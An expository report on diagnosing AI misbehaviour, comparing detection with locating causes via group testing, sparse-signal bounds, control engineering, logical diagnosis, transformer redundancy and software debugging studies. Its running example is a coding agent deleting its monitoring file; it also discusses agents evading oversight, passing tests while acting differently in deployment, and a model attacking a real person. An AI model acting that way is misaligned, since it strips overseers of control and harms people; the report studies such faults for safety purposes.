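# The gap between detecting AI misbehaviour and locating what to fix

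## What do detecting, locating, explaining and repairing a fault mean?

Fault diagnosis is the part of engineering concerned with finding out why a system has gone wrong. It was developed for machinery and later software, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer who catches such a program cheating on a test or destroying a file may not know which instruction, training example or internal part caused the behaviour, and so may not know what to change. Some researchers hold that a proper repair depends on finding the cause, while others think it is often enough to catch the misbehaviour and then train it away or block it.

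### How language models work

A language model takes text as input and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, software picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The units sit in layers, and each layer passes its results, called activations, to the next. The activations are recalculated for every input, while the weights normally stay fixed when people use the model.

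Most leading models share one design, the transformer, in which every layer has two main parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up the name it refers to. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, transforming the information there and often supplying remembered facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe both parts as making additions to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives activations *h* computes

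*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

and passes *h″* on. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out, or swap in the value it had on a different input, and watch what happens to the output. Much of the search for faults inside models rests on this. Interpreting the contributions is harder, since a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, patterns across many units at once, that match one concept each.

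Developers set a model's weights through training. In pretraining, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, people or an automatic check reward some and penalise others, and the algorithm makes the rewarded kind more likely. If the check is whether a program passes its tests, training reinforces any behaviour that gets programs to pass, including tricks the developers never thought of.

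A finished product also has text and software around the model. The system prompt is a standing instruction from the developer that comes before the user's words. Many models also write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the code that assembles the model's input, sends its commands to the tools and brings back the results. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists planning, memory, tool use, observation and stopping among the things that scaffolding has to handle. Any of these can go wrong while the model itself works as it should.

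### Four tasks and a deleted file

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a slow web service faster. The project folder contains a monitoring file, a short program that records each command the agent runs so that staff can review it. When the agent finishes, the service is faster, but the monitoring file is gone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, opens with a case much like this one, in which a company catches its model deleting the code that oversees it.

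Detection means establishing that a system misbehaves, or that something in it is wrong. In control engineering, the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) treats it as a binary decision about whether any fault is present. For the coding agent, an alarm on missing files would be enough. Vaguer kinds of misbehaviour need a definition first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of models that turn broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, counts answers that show intent to harm or control humans or that promote illegal or unethical acts, but not answers that only express a wish for more power. The researchers gave each model 44 prompts, had another language model grade the answers against a rubric, and read a sample of the high-scoring answers to confirm that most were true positives. A detector succeeds if it catches most of the misbehaviour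 and raises few false alarms, even if nobody knows the cause.

Locating a fault means finding the input, step, training data, reward or internal component responsible. Control engineers call this isolation. It requires a separate decision for every component that might have failed, so the FDITOOLS guide rates it as much harder than detection. Symptoms can also mislead. *Finding faults* (2021), a study of diagnostics for computer-controlled industrial systems, points out that they often include secondary misbehaviour, which is a consequence of the primary fault and not the root cause.

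Locating an agent's fault means searching its transcript. The transcript may run to hundreds of steps, while a single early decision introduces the error, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, and scores guesses at two levels of precision. Step accuracy is the chance of naming that exact step. Agent accuracy, for systems with several agents working together, is the chance that the named step belongs to the right agent, so a guess can miss the step and still count as correct.

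Calling a step "responsible" also requires a test. *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing agent failures, uses a counterfactual test that treats a step as responsible if a correct alternative was feasible there and substituting it would have turned failure into success. In its illustrative case, one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count appears at step 19. DeFA identifies step 16 as responsible, which matches the human-readable answer key. A language model makes that judgement from the record of the run. An investigator can get stronger evidence by running an actual counterfactual test, which means changing one suspected cause, holding the rest fixed, and measuring whether the behaviour changes.

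An explanation describes how the cause produces the misbehaviour, and a diagnosis consists of both the location and the explanation. Suppose the staff cut the sentence "remove anything the service does not need" from their request, and the agent stops deleting the file. They have located a cause in the prompt, but they still don't know whether the agent read the sentence as covering the monitor or used it as a pretext. A good explanation predicts what happens in untried situations. If the agent misread the sentence, restoring it with the words "but keep the monitoring file" should end the deletions. If the agent wanted a pretext, the deletions should return when it finds another.

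A real incident can need more than one explanation. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 security incident, the model Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) identifies two underlying issues. The model justified its attacks with claims that the information available to it did not support, and it often carried out attacks that it would call harmful when questioned separately. The investigators suggest that the second issue may reflect alignment training that failed to generalise. This narrows the search to a stage of training but does not identify a particular example or reward.

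A repair is a change that stops the misbehaviour, including in cases that weren't used to develop it, without damaging other behaviour. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) separates a fault, which is a state of the system, from a failure, which is an event that results from it. If the agent tends to delete whatever slows its work, write-protecting the monitoring file is only a symptom patch. It prevents one failure, but the fault remains, and the agent may delete the audit log next. A change that makes the agent refuse to delete anything isn't a repair either, because it removes a skill users need.

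A developer may know what to fix and still be unable to fix it. Wang and colleagues note that a check may detect a failure that the available edits are too broad to repair locally, for example when the only option is to regenerate the whole piece of work. A company that rents access to a model over the internet is often in a similar position, because it can rewrite its prompts and tools but can't change the model's weights.

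### Where a cause can lie

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from aviation the idea that accidents come from a chain of causes. It counts training data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding as system factors, and the task, the tools and the available information as contextual factors. These two kinds of factors lead to cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, which come last in the chain. A fault can therefore be correctly located in several places. For the deleted file, all of the following could be true.

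| Level | Where the fault is | A change at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The request makes no exception for monitoring | Name the files to keep |
| Test environment, if this was a trial | Nothing in the mock project shows that anyone uses the records | Build a more realistic trial |
| Tool or serving software | The command line accepts deletions anywhere in the folder | Restrict permissions |
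| Training data | Many examples show programmers stripping out logging code for speed | Remove them or add counterexamples |
| Reward | Training scored speed and ignored lost monitoring | Penalise the loss and retrain |
| Internal representation | The model's activations represent monitoring code much as they represent clutter | Alter that representation |

An agent's outward behaviour is a poor guide to the level of the system at fault. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that gives generic instead of personal advice. This looks like a weakness of the model, but the cause is a limit on how often the agent may query the order database. A coding agent may likewise leave a bug in place because its scaffolding didn't pass on all the error messages. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) similarly separates security problems caused by a compromised external tool from those caused by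 a model that is susceptible to hostile instructions in its input.

The best place to intervene also doesn't have to be where the fault originated. A model's knowledge of the news ends with its training data. In September 2024 Anthropic added a passage to the system prompt of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling it not to call later events unverified or rumours and simply to mention its cutoff date. Ezell and colleagues think confusing answers about recent news may have prompted the change. If so, a few sentences in the prompt dealt with a problem that came from pretraining, without any retraining. For much the same reason, Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to classify borderline cases in whichever way most helps them find a correction. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of the system but also expresses the task, so it could be classified under either.

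### Four causes, four fixes

Some differences in cause change the fix, as the deleted file shows. The instruction may have been ambiguous, since "Remove anything the service does not need" can reasonably cover a monitor. The obvious remedy is then a clearer sentence in the request or the system prompt. Or the agent may have mistaken the file for a leftover copy while trying to cut delays. For a model that is merely confused, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a simple safeguard, a text-matching rule that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them.

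A shortcut that training rewarded is harder to contain. Suppose that during reinforcement learning the agent scored higher for faster programs, and that deleting logging code made programs faster. The approval rule would catch the deletion, but the agent could still empty the file or switch off the monitor, because training strengthened whatever saved time. The company, or the developer it buys from, has to change the scoring and retrain the agent.

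The remaining possibility is that the agent deleted the file because it recorded what the agent had done. By the post's reasoning, such an agent would get round the text-matching rule, so the company would need more robust and expensive measures. It might run its monitoring on a machine the agent cannot reach, or withdraw the model altogether. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues draw the same contrast with a coding agent that plants a bug in its own monitoring code. They say that a scheming model and a confused one both require a response, but that the responses differ greatly.

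These four causes overlap. The post classes a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. A rewarded shortcut could be either, and the reward could also produce an intent to evade oversight. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on such investigations, argues that the act alone doesn't show whether it was a mistake or misalignment. Investigators have to vary the situation to find out.

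### Does repair depend on diagnosis?

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the view that repair depends on diagnosis into a procedure. An engineer first localises the components that cause a behaviour, which the paper equates with diagnosis, and then manipulates those components to change the output. One reason for this order, given by Barez and colleagues, is that a developer may need to know which parts of the model encode a capability to remove it without degrading others.

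In the same survey, Barez and colleagues also ask whether anyone would still need to understand a system's mechanism if a developer could guarantee its safety by other means. They find no agreement in the field, though they expect analysis of mechanisms to remain indispensable in the near term. They describe the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer as largely untested, and they caution that even confirming a mechanism doesn't automatically let developers control the behaviour. They allow that partial understanding with strong behavioural safeguards may already be enough for general services.

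A defender of detection plus retraining or blocking could argue that the company needn't find out which of the four possible causes led to the deleted file, even though each has a different fix. The company could move the monitor to a separate machine, penalise deletions in training, require approval for risky commands, and test again. That would cover the vague instruction and the mistake, and quite possibly the shortcut. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so an agent bent on evading oversight might pass the new test and carry on afterwards. Approvals and separate machines also slow down every job, even if the only problem was one vague sentence. Much then depends on how often a fix made without knowing the cause leaves behind something that later tests miss, and on whether investigators find the right cause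 often enough to justify the search.

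## Why can a fault be detectable but hard to locate?

Finding out why a coding agent deletes its monitoring file usually takes far more evidence than noticing that it is gone. Most of the reasons also apply outside AI. Statisticians, control engineers and logicians worked them out for blood tests, chemical plants and electronic circuits, and in several cases they can calculate the difference in evidence needed.

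### More possible answers

One perfectly reliable yes/no test can settle whether there is a fault. Finding which one of 1,024 training files caused it takes 10 such tests, because each test can be relied on to rule out at most half of the remaining files, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If two files are at fault, there are 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 possible pairs. Eighteen tests have only 262,144 possible combinations of results, so any method needs at least 19 to be sure of identifying the pair.

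The general problem goes back to 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed screening American conscripts for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. A single test on the mixture shows whether anyone in the pool has the disease, but not who. For *n* items of which *k* are defective, Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, give the limit on what *T* tests can achieve:

chance of naming the right set ≤ 2ᵀ / C(*n*, *k*)

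where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. After five tests on the 1,024 files, an investigator looking for one bad file has at most a 32 in 1,024 chance of naming it, about 3%. The first test would have been enough for detection.

A simple method, repeated halving, nearly reaches the limit. The investigator tests half the suspects, keeps that half if the result is positive or the other half if it is negative, and repeats. This finds one bad file in 10 tests, and two in at most 20. Even a million suspects need only 20 tests for a single fault, so the number of suspects alone doesn't make a fault hard to locate. The difficulty depends more on how much work each test takes, since testing a pool of training files may mean retraining the model without them. Halving also requires choosing each pool after seeing the last result. If the investigator has to choose every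 pool in advance and can't tolerate any chance of error, the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of faults, until testing each item separately is just as good.

### Comparing noisy rates

Language models rarely behave the same way in every run. Suppose the agent deletes the monitoring file in 13% of runs. The chance of seeing no deletions in 22 runs is 0.87²², or just under 5%, so there is about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single deletion is enough to confirm the behaviour, provided the file can't disappear for an innocent reason.

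Now suppose the staff suspect a sentence in the request, and that cutting it would lower the rate to 5%. A few runs without a deletion prove little, because most runs had none to begin with. The staff have to tell two rates apart, and the usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

*N* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ = 0.13, *p*₂ = 0.05 and *p̄* is their average. The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. The answer is about 200 runs per condition. Testing ten hypotheses against one shared baseline takes eleven conditions and about 2,200 runs, a hundred times as many as detection did.

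Even that estimate is optimistic, because with ten comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false lead can reach 40% when none of the suspects matters. Keeping the overall risk to 5% means testing each suspect at the 0.5% level, which raises the total to about 3,700 runs.

The number of runs needed depends even more on the size of the effect. If the sentence is the whole cause and cutting it ends the deletions, around 55 runs per condition are enough. If it is one of several causes and cutting it only lowers the rate from 13% to 10%, the staff need nearly 1,800 per condition. Such partial causes are to be expected when several motives interact in a real model.

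### Weak signals in many places

Sometimes the evidence is spread so thinly that no single place stands out. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) models this with *n* measurements, which could be readings from *n* places inside a neural network. Most are noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A small fraction, *n*^(−β), have their mean shifted up by √(2*r* log *n*), where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β makes the shifted measurements rarer, and a larger *r* makes the shift larger.

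Each goal has a boundary value of *r*. As *n* grows, no test does better than guessing when *r* is below the detection boundary, while the best tests make almost no errors when *r* is above it. Donoho and Jin give that boundary, and *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) lists it with the boundaries for recovering the shifted measurements. With *n* = 1,000,000 and β = 0.6, about 250 measurements are shifted, and the boundaries are as follows.

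| Goal | Boundary for *r* | Value at β = 0.6 | Shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that some are shifted | β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾; (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Identify most of them | β | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Identify exactly which ones | (1 + √(1 − β))² | 2.66 | 8.6 |

Between the first two boundaries, an investigator can be confident that something is wrong and still be unable to produce a useful list of locations. For example, Donoho and Jin simulated a million measurements and shifted a thousand of them by 2.04. About 23 of the unshifted measurements should exceed 4.07 by chance, and about 21 of the shifted ones should exceed it too. An investigator who counts 44 where chance predicts 23 has an excess of more than four standard deviations, which is strong evidence of a signal. But roughly half of those 44 are noise, and the other 979 or so shifted measurements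 fall below the cut-off, among far more noise. Higher criticism, the method Donoho and Jin studied, makes this comparison at many cut-offs and takes the largest standardised excess.

These boundaries hold in the limit of very large *n*. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample needed close to the detection boundary can be enormous, so with a million measurements, an *r* just above 0.1 does not guarantee detection.

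Taking all the measurements at once wastes effort that an investigator could focus on promising places after a rough look everywhere. Castro (2012), in *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation*, shows that with the same total effort, *s* shifted measurements then need a shift of only about √(2/*s*) for detection and √(2 log *s*) for exact location, however large *n* is. For 250 shifted measurements, these are about 0.09 and 3.3, compared with 1.7 and 8.6 when all the measurements are taken at once. Both tasks get easier, but detection improves more, so the ratio of the shift needed for location to the shift needed for detection grows from about 5 to about 37. The gain for location also depends on being able to inspect places one at a time. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (2011) finds natural classes of sparse signals for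 which choosing each measurement based on earlier results barely helps to locate them.

### Faults with the same signature

Control engineers monitor a machine through residuals, signals computed from its inputs and measured outputs that stay near zero while it works normally. A fault is detectable if it moves at least one residual. To find out which fault has occurred, engineers compare the pattern of residuals that moved with the signature of each possible fault. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, writes the signatures as the columns of a matrix, with 1 where a fault affects a residual and 0 where it doesn't. If two faults have identical columns, engineers can't tell them apart by comparing these patterns, even with more data from the same residuals.

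For the coding agent, suppose the possible faults are a vague request and a reward that favours speed above all else, and that the company measures deletions on two tasks.

| Residual | Bad reward | Vague request |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions on the original task | 1 | 1 |
| Deletions on a longer task, same wording | 1 | 1 |

Both faults are detectable because neither column is all zeros, but neither can be isolated because the columns are identical. Running the same two tasks ten thousand more times would only confirm that the agent deletes files. The company needs a measurement that the two faults affect differently, such as deletions after someone rewrites the request to protect the file. That would add a row with 1 in the first column and 0 in the second.

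Varga also counts the measurements each task needs. Apart from special cases, detection needs more measurements than there are unknown disturbances. Strong isolation, which can separate any number of simultaneous faults, needs at least as many measurements as there are disturbances and possible faults combined. With two disturbances and ten possible faults, detection needs at least 3 measurements and strong isolation at least 12. Separating faults that occur one at a time can take fewer. According to the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, engineers can check detectability one fault at a time, but isolability depends on all the faults together. Adding another possible fault to the list can therefore make isolation impossible where it was possible before.

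Isolation can also work in only one direction. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses a model of three connected water tanks to show how engineers tabulate which other diagnoses remain possible for each true fault. With the third row added, deletions after the rewrite rule out the vague request as the only cause. An absence of deletions is weaker evidence against the reward, because the reward's effect may have been too small to show up.

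### Several diagnoses for one observation

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gives a logical version of the same problem. He starts from a description of how each component behaves when it works, together with an observation that conflicts with that description. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that assuming those are faulty, and all the others healthy, removes the contradiction. Minimal means that no smaller part of the set would do. (Elsewhere in this report, a diagnosis also includes an explanation of how the cause produces the misbehaviour.)

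One of Reiter's examples has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which receives 3 and 2 and should output 6. Adder A1 sums the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 sums those of M2 and M3. Both adders should give 12, but A1 gives 10. Four diagnoses fit:

- M1 is faulty.
- A1 is faulty.
- M2 and M3 are both faulty. M2 outputs 4, and M3 makes up for it by outputting 8.
- M2 and A2 are both faulty. M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds wrongly but happens to give 12.

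Reiter's method for finding diagnoses starts from groups of components that can't all be working correctly. Here one such group is M1, M2 and A1, and another is M1, M3, A1 and A2. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every such group, and it can't include any component that could be removed without breaking that rule.

Further measurements narrow down the possible diagnoses. If M1's output reads 4, M1 is the only minimal diagnosis. If it reads 6, the engineer has to check M2 and, if M2's output is wrong, M3 as well. The wrong total at A1 was enough to detect the fault, but locating it can take three more readings. Reiter notes that people usually favour single-fault diagnoses because they expect components to fail independently. That assumption is reasonable for separate chips, but much less so for parts of a network that were trained together.

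Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar ambiguity in neural networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They trained one to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of the network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly on their own, and more than one algorithm perfectly matched its internal states. The researchers note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a standard search in transformers can return circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a task) that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. Edits at different locations may likewise have the same effect.

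### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose the vague request and the bad reward are each enough to make the agent delete the file. The deletions then stop only if both are fixed, because either one will still cause them. An investigator who tests each fix separately will see no change and wrongly conclude that neither the request nor the reward is a cause.

The halving method also fails if the two bad training files are in different halves. Removing either half leaves the misbehaviour in place, so neither half appears to contain a cause. Testing every pair among ten suspect files means 45 more conditions, or about 9,000 runs at 200 per condition. Removing all ten and restoring each one on its own takes fewer runs, and it works here because either bad file will bring the behaviour back. But it fails when two files produce the behaviour only in combination.

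Language models have this kind of redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 normally continues with "Mary". Three attention heads produce much of this preference for the right name over the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference measures 2.57 and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model.

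To find the backups, the researchers first remove the main heads and then check which other heads have become more important. A score of 1 means the method ranks every known backup above every other head, and 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It works only if the investigator has already found the right main heads. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

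Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups are inactive until something switches them on. In four larger models, they gradually weakened and then reversed the main signal behind true-or-false answers, instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those were counterweights, which push against the main signal. Removing the signal also removes that opposing push, which looks like repair. The researchers could partly predict the strength of these links from the model's weights alone, so an investigator might be able to shortlist compensating parts without testing every pair. On either account, removing a single component can give a badly wrong estimate of its importance.

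The amount of redundancy varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines image-reading models when a picture contradicts what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a whole group of heads flipped some answers, and 85.5% of those didn't flip when the researchers removed any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models represent whether something is alive, found no strong, compact backup after removing the circuit it had located, though it doesn't rule out a more diffuse one.

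### How far the formal models apply

None of these models was built for neural networks, and Reiter's fits them worst. His theory requires a description of what each component should do, which we have for a multiplier in a circuit but not for a single neuron. If a bad reward shaped the network, there may be no broken part, since every weight has the value that training gave it. His theory also mainly concerns static systems, whereas an agent's run takes many steps. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends it to changing systems, but the set of possible diagnoses may then be infinite.

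Varga's results assume linear equations that connect each fault to the measurements, and no one can write those down for a language model's training data. The counting argument assumes that the true cause is on the list. The statistical boundaries assume shifts of equal size and noise with limited correlations, but a single concept in a network may move thousands of activations together. According to *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), the detection problem also changes markedly if the shifted measurements have a different spread. The exact thresholds therefore don't carry over to language models, but the problems of identical signatures and redundant causes do, because they don't depend on the details of the equations.

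### When location is as easy as detection

The gap between detection and location can also disappear. In the sparse-signal model, all three boundaries approach *r* = 1 as β approaches 1, where only a handful of measurements are shifted. For a million measurements, *r* = 1 corresponds to a shift of about 5.3 standard deviations, roughly the largest that noise alone would produce. A shifted measurement must then stand out individually to be detected, which also reveals its position.

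*The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression* (2019) describes a case where each measurement mixes a large number of possible influences. Many of these are real, but they make up only a small fraction of the total. If the signal is strong enough, it is possible to identify nearly all the real influences with slightly more than a critical number of measurements, but with slightly fewer, an investigator can't even distinguish the data from suitably matched noise.

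Engineers can sometimes design systems and tests so that faults are easy to locate. If each residual responds to only one fault, the alarm that goes off identifies the fault. If a company changes only the system prompt between two evaluations, and the agent starts deleting files only after the change, the new prompt is the only candidate cause. The company still has to find which sentence in the prompt is responsible.

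## How do software engineers get from a failed test to the faulty code?

Ordinary software is much easier to debug than a language model. Someone wrote each line for a reason, an engineer can read it, and rerunning a test usually takes little effort and gives the same result every time. If finding a fault ever leads easily to a repair, it should do so in ordinary software. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, divide debugging into finding the faulty statements, understanding the root cause, and working out a change that removes it. They complain that most automated methods only help find the statements, on the assumption that a programmer who sees the faulty line will immediately know what is wrong with it.

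### Scoring each line by the tests that run it

The most studied methods, known as spectrum-based fault localization, need only a set of tests and a record of which lines ran in each one. Lines that run in many failing tests and few passing ones get a high suspiciousness score, and the programmer starts reading at the top of the list. Let *F* and *P* be the total numbers of failing and passing tests, and *f* and *p* the numbers of each that run a given line. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, give the two best-known formulas as

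Tarantula = (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)

Ochiai = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

They also examine a less familiar one, Op2 = *f* − *p*/(*P* + 1). Suppose a program fails 4 of its 100 tests, and three of its lines have the following records.

| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Tarantula | Ochiai | Op2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 3.96 |
| B | 4 | 96 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.01 |
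| C | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 3.00 |

Line A scores 1 / (1 + 4/96) = 0.96 on Tarantula and 4 / √(4 × 8) = 0.71 on Ochiai. Line B runs in every test, so it could be start-up code. Both formulas rank line C first and line B well down the list.

But C could be error-handling code. Suppose A converts dates and gets leap years wrong. In three of the failing tests, A produces an impossible date, which triggers C to print an error message. In the fourth, the date is wrong but possible, so C never runs and the output is incorrect. The four passing tests that run A contain only ordinary dates. C gets a perfect Tarantula score because it runs only after something else has gone wrong, so it ranks above A, which contains the fault.

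Op2 avoids this mistake by scoring any line that runs in all the failing tests above any line that doesn't, so A comes first and C last. This works if the program has a single fault, but if it has two and C caused three of the failures, Op2 ranks a real fault last. The counts are the same whether or not C is faulty, so no formula based on them can distinguish the two cases. Lines that always run together also get identical scores, like the machine faults with identical signatures in the previous section.

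### Changing something and running the program again

Some methods change the input or the code and rerun the program. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt described in 2002, shrinks the input that makes a program fail. Given a long file that crashes a program, it removes a chunk and reruns the program. If the program still crashes, it continues with the shorter file. When no chunk can be removed without ending the crash, it tries smaller chunks. It stops when removing any one of the remaining pieces would end the crash. Engineers can do the same with the list of changes between a working version and a broken one. They then know which piece of the input or which change matters, but not necessarily what the code does wrong with it.

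Mutation-based localization makes one small change to the program at a time, such as turning a plus into a minus, and reruns the tests. A method called MUSE gives a line a high score if changing it makes failing tests pass and rarely breaks passing ones. Another, Metallaxis, counts any difference in how a failing test fails, such as a new error message. Both run counterfactual tests on every line they can edit, which takes a lot of computation. Pearson and colleagues needed over 100,000 hours of processor time to score 3,637 faults, or more than 27 hours per fault.

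A programmer can also work backwards from the wrong output using a dynamic slice, which contains only the statements that influenced a chosen value in a particular run. *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* compares slices with statistical rankings on 37 real bugs and 37 planted ones in open-source C programs. A programmer following the slice would read 42 lines on average before reaching the defect, compared with 157 using the ranking. Checking the five most suspicious lines first and then switching to the slice lowers the average to 35. These figures assume that the programmer recognises the defect on reaching it.

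### What programmers do with a ranked list

Parnin and Orso tested that assumption on 34 graduate students at Georgia Tech, some of whom had worked in industry for years. The students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. In a 2,403-line version of the game Tetris, a square block rose up the screen when the player tried to rotate it. In NanoXML, a 4,408-line library for reading XML files, a file with matching tags produced an error about mismatched ones. The tool listed statements as ranked by Tarantula, and clicking on one opened it in the editor.

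The main experiment divided 24 students into two groups, one using the list for Tetris and the other for NanoXML. On Tetris, students with the list took 12 minutes 42 seconds on average and those without it 14:14, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the ten strongest students, who fixed both bugs, the list cut the time from 14:28 to 8:51, a statistically significant difference. On NanoXML, the harder bug, the list made no significant difference (20:16 with it and 22:30 without). Parnin and Orso point out that the NanoXML bug came with a stack trace, a printout of the functions that were running when the error occurred, so everyone already had a place to start.

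The other ten students used the list for both bugs, but the researchers had moved the faulty lines in the lists given to half of them. The Tetris fault dropped from 7th place to 35th, and the NanoXML fault rose from 83rd to 16th. Neither move had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML ranking were slower (18:30 against 15:12). Students jumped around the list looking for lines that fitted their own theory of the bug, rather than reading from top to bottom. Four of those with the worse Tetris ranking found the fault through the 3rd-ranked line, which was in the same function.

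The logs also show that ten students in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line, and only one of them then stopped using the list. The others went on for another ten minutes on average, and the students spent 61% of their time searching after they had already seen the fault. Parnin and Orso conclude that the line alone didn't give them enough context to understand the problem. Ten people is a small sample, and the logs don't show how much of the extra time went on puzzling over the right line and how much on irrelevant ones, but either way the students hadn't recognised the fault when they saw it.

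A later study, *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2016), was much more favourable to ranked lists. In it, 36 professional programmers worked on 16 real bugs from projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. A third of the programmers had a list that ranked the faulty lines in the top five, a third had a list that ranked them sixth to tenth, and a third had no list.

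| | Faulty lines in top 5 | Faulty lines in places 6–10 | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11 min | 16 min | 26 min |

Rank mattered in this study. Most of the professionals checked the first five statements in order, and then many lost patience. Xia and colleagues suggest that moving a fault from 83rd place to 16th had no effect in the earlier study because both positions are too low to be useful. One bug in their study could be fixed just by changing "dim / 2", which discarded a fraction, to "0.5*dim". None of the three programmers without a list fixed it, while the three with the best list did so in 7 to 16 minutes.

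However, the researchers made these lists themselves instead of using a localization method. They shuffled the statements that ran during the tests and put the faulty ones at positions they chose. The study therefore measures how much a good location helps, not how often a tool can supply one. The programmers also had only the tests and no description of the bug, and the researchers had excluded bugs that looked too easy or too hard. The location was not enough by itself, since nearly all the programmers paused the program at the suspicious lines and inspected the values there before changing anything.

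Xia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which students debugged toy programs of 17 to 500 lines. The ranked list seemed to make the students slightly worse at finding faults. There is little other evidence of this kind. *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques* (Ang, Perez and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the response to Parnin and Orso and found new ways to score rankings and explain results, but few user studies.

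### Real faults and missing code

Researchers usually test a localization method on faults whose position they know, and the easiest way to get those is to plant them. Pearson and colleagues checked whether results on planted faults carry over to real ones by running seven methods on 3,242 planted faults in real Java programs and on 323 faults that the programs' developers had made and fixed. Earlier papers had made ten claims that one of these methods was better than another. Seven held on the planted faults, though most of the differences were tiny. None held on the real faults, where four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference.

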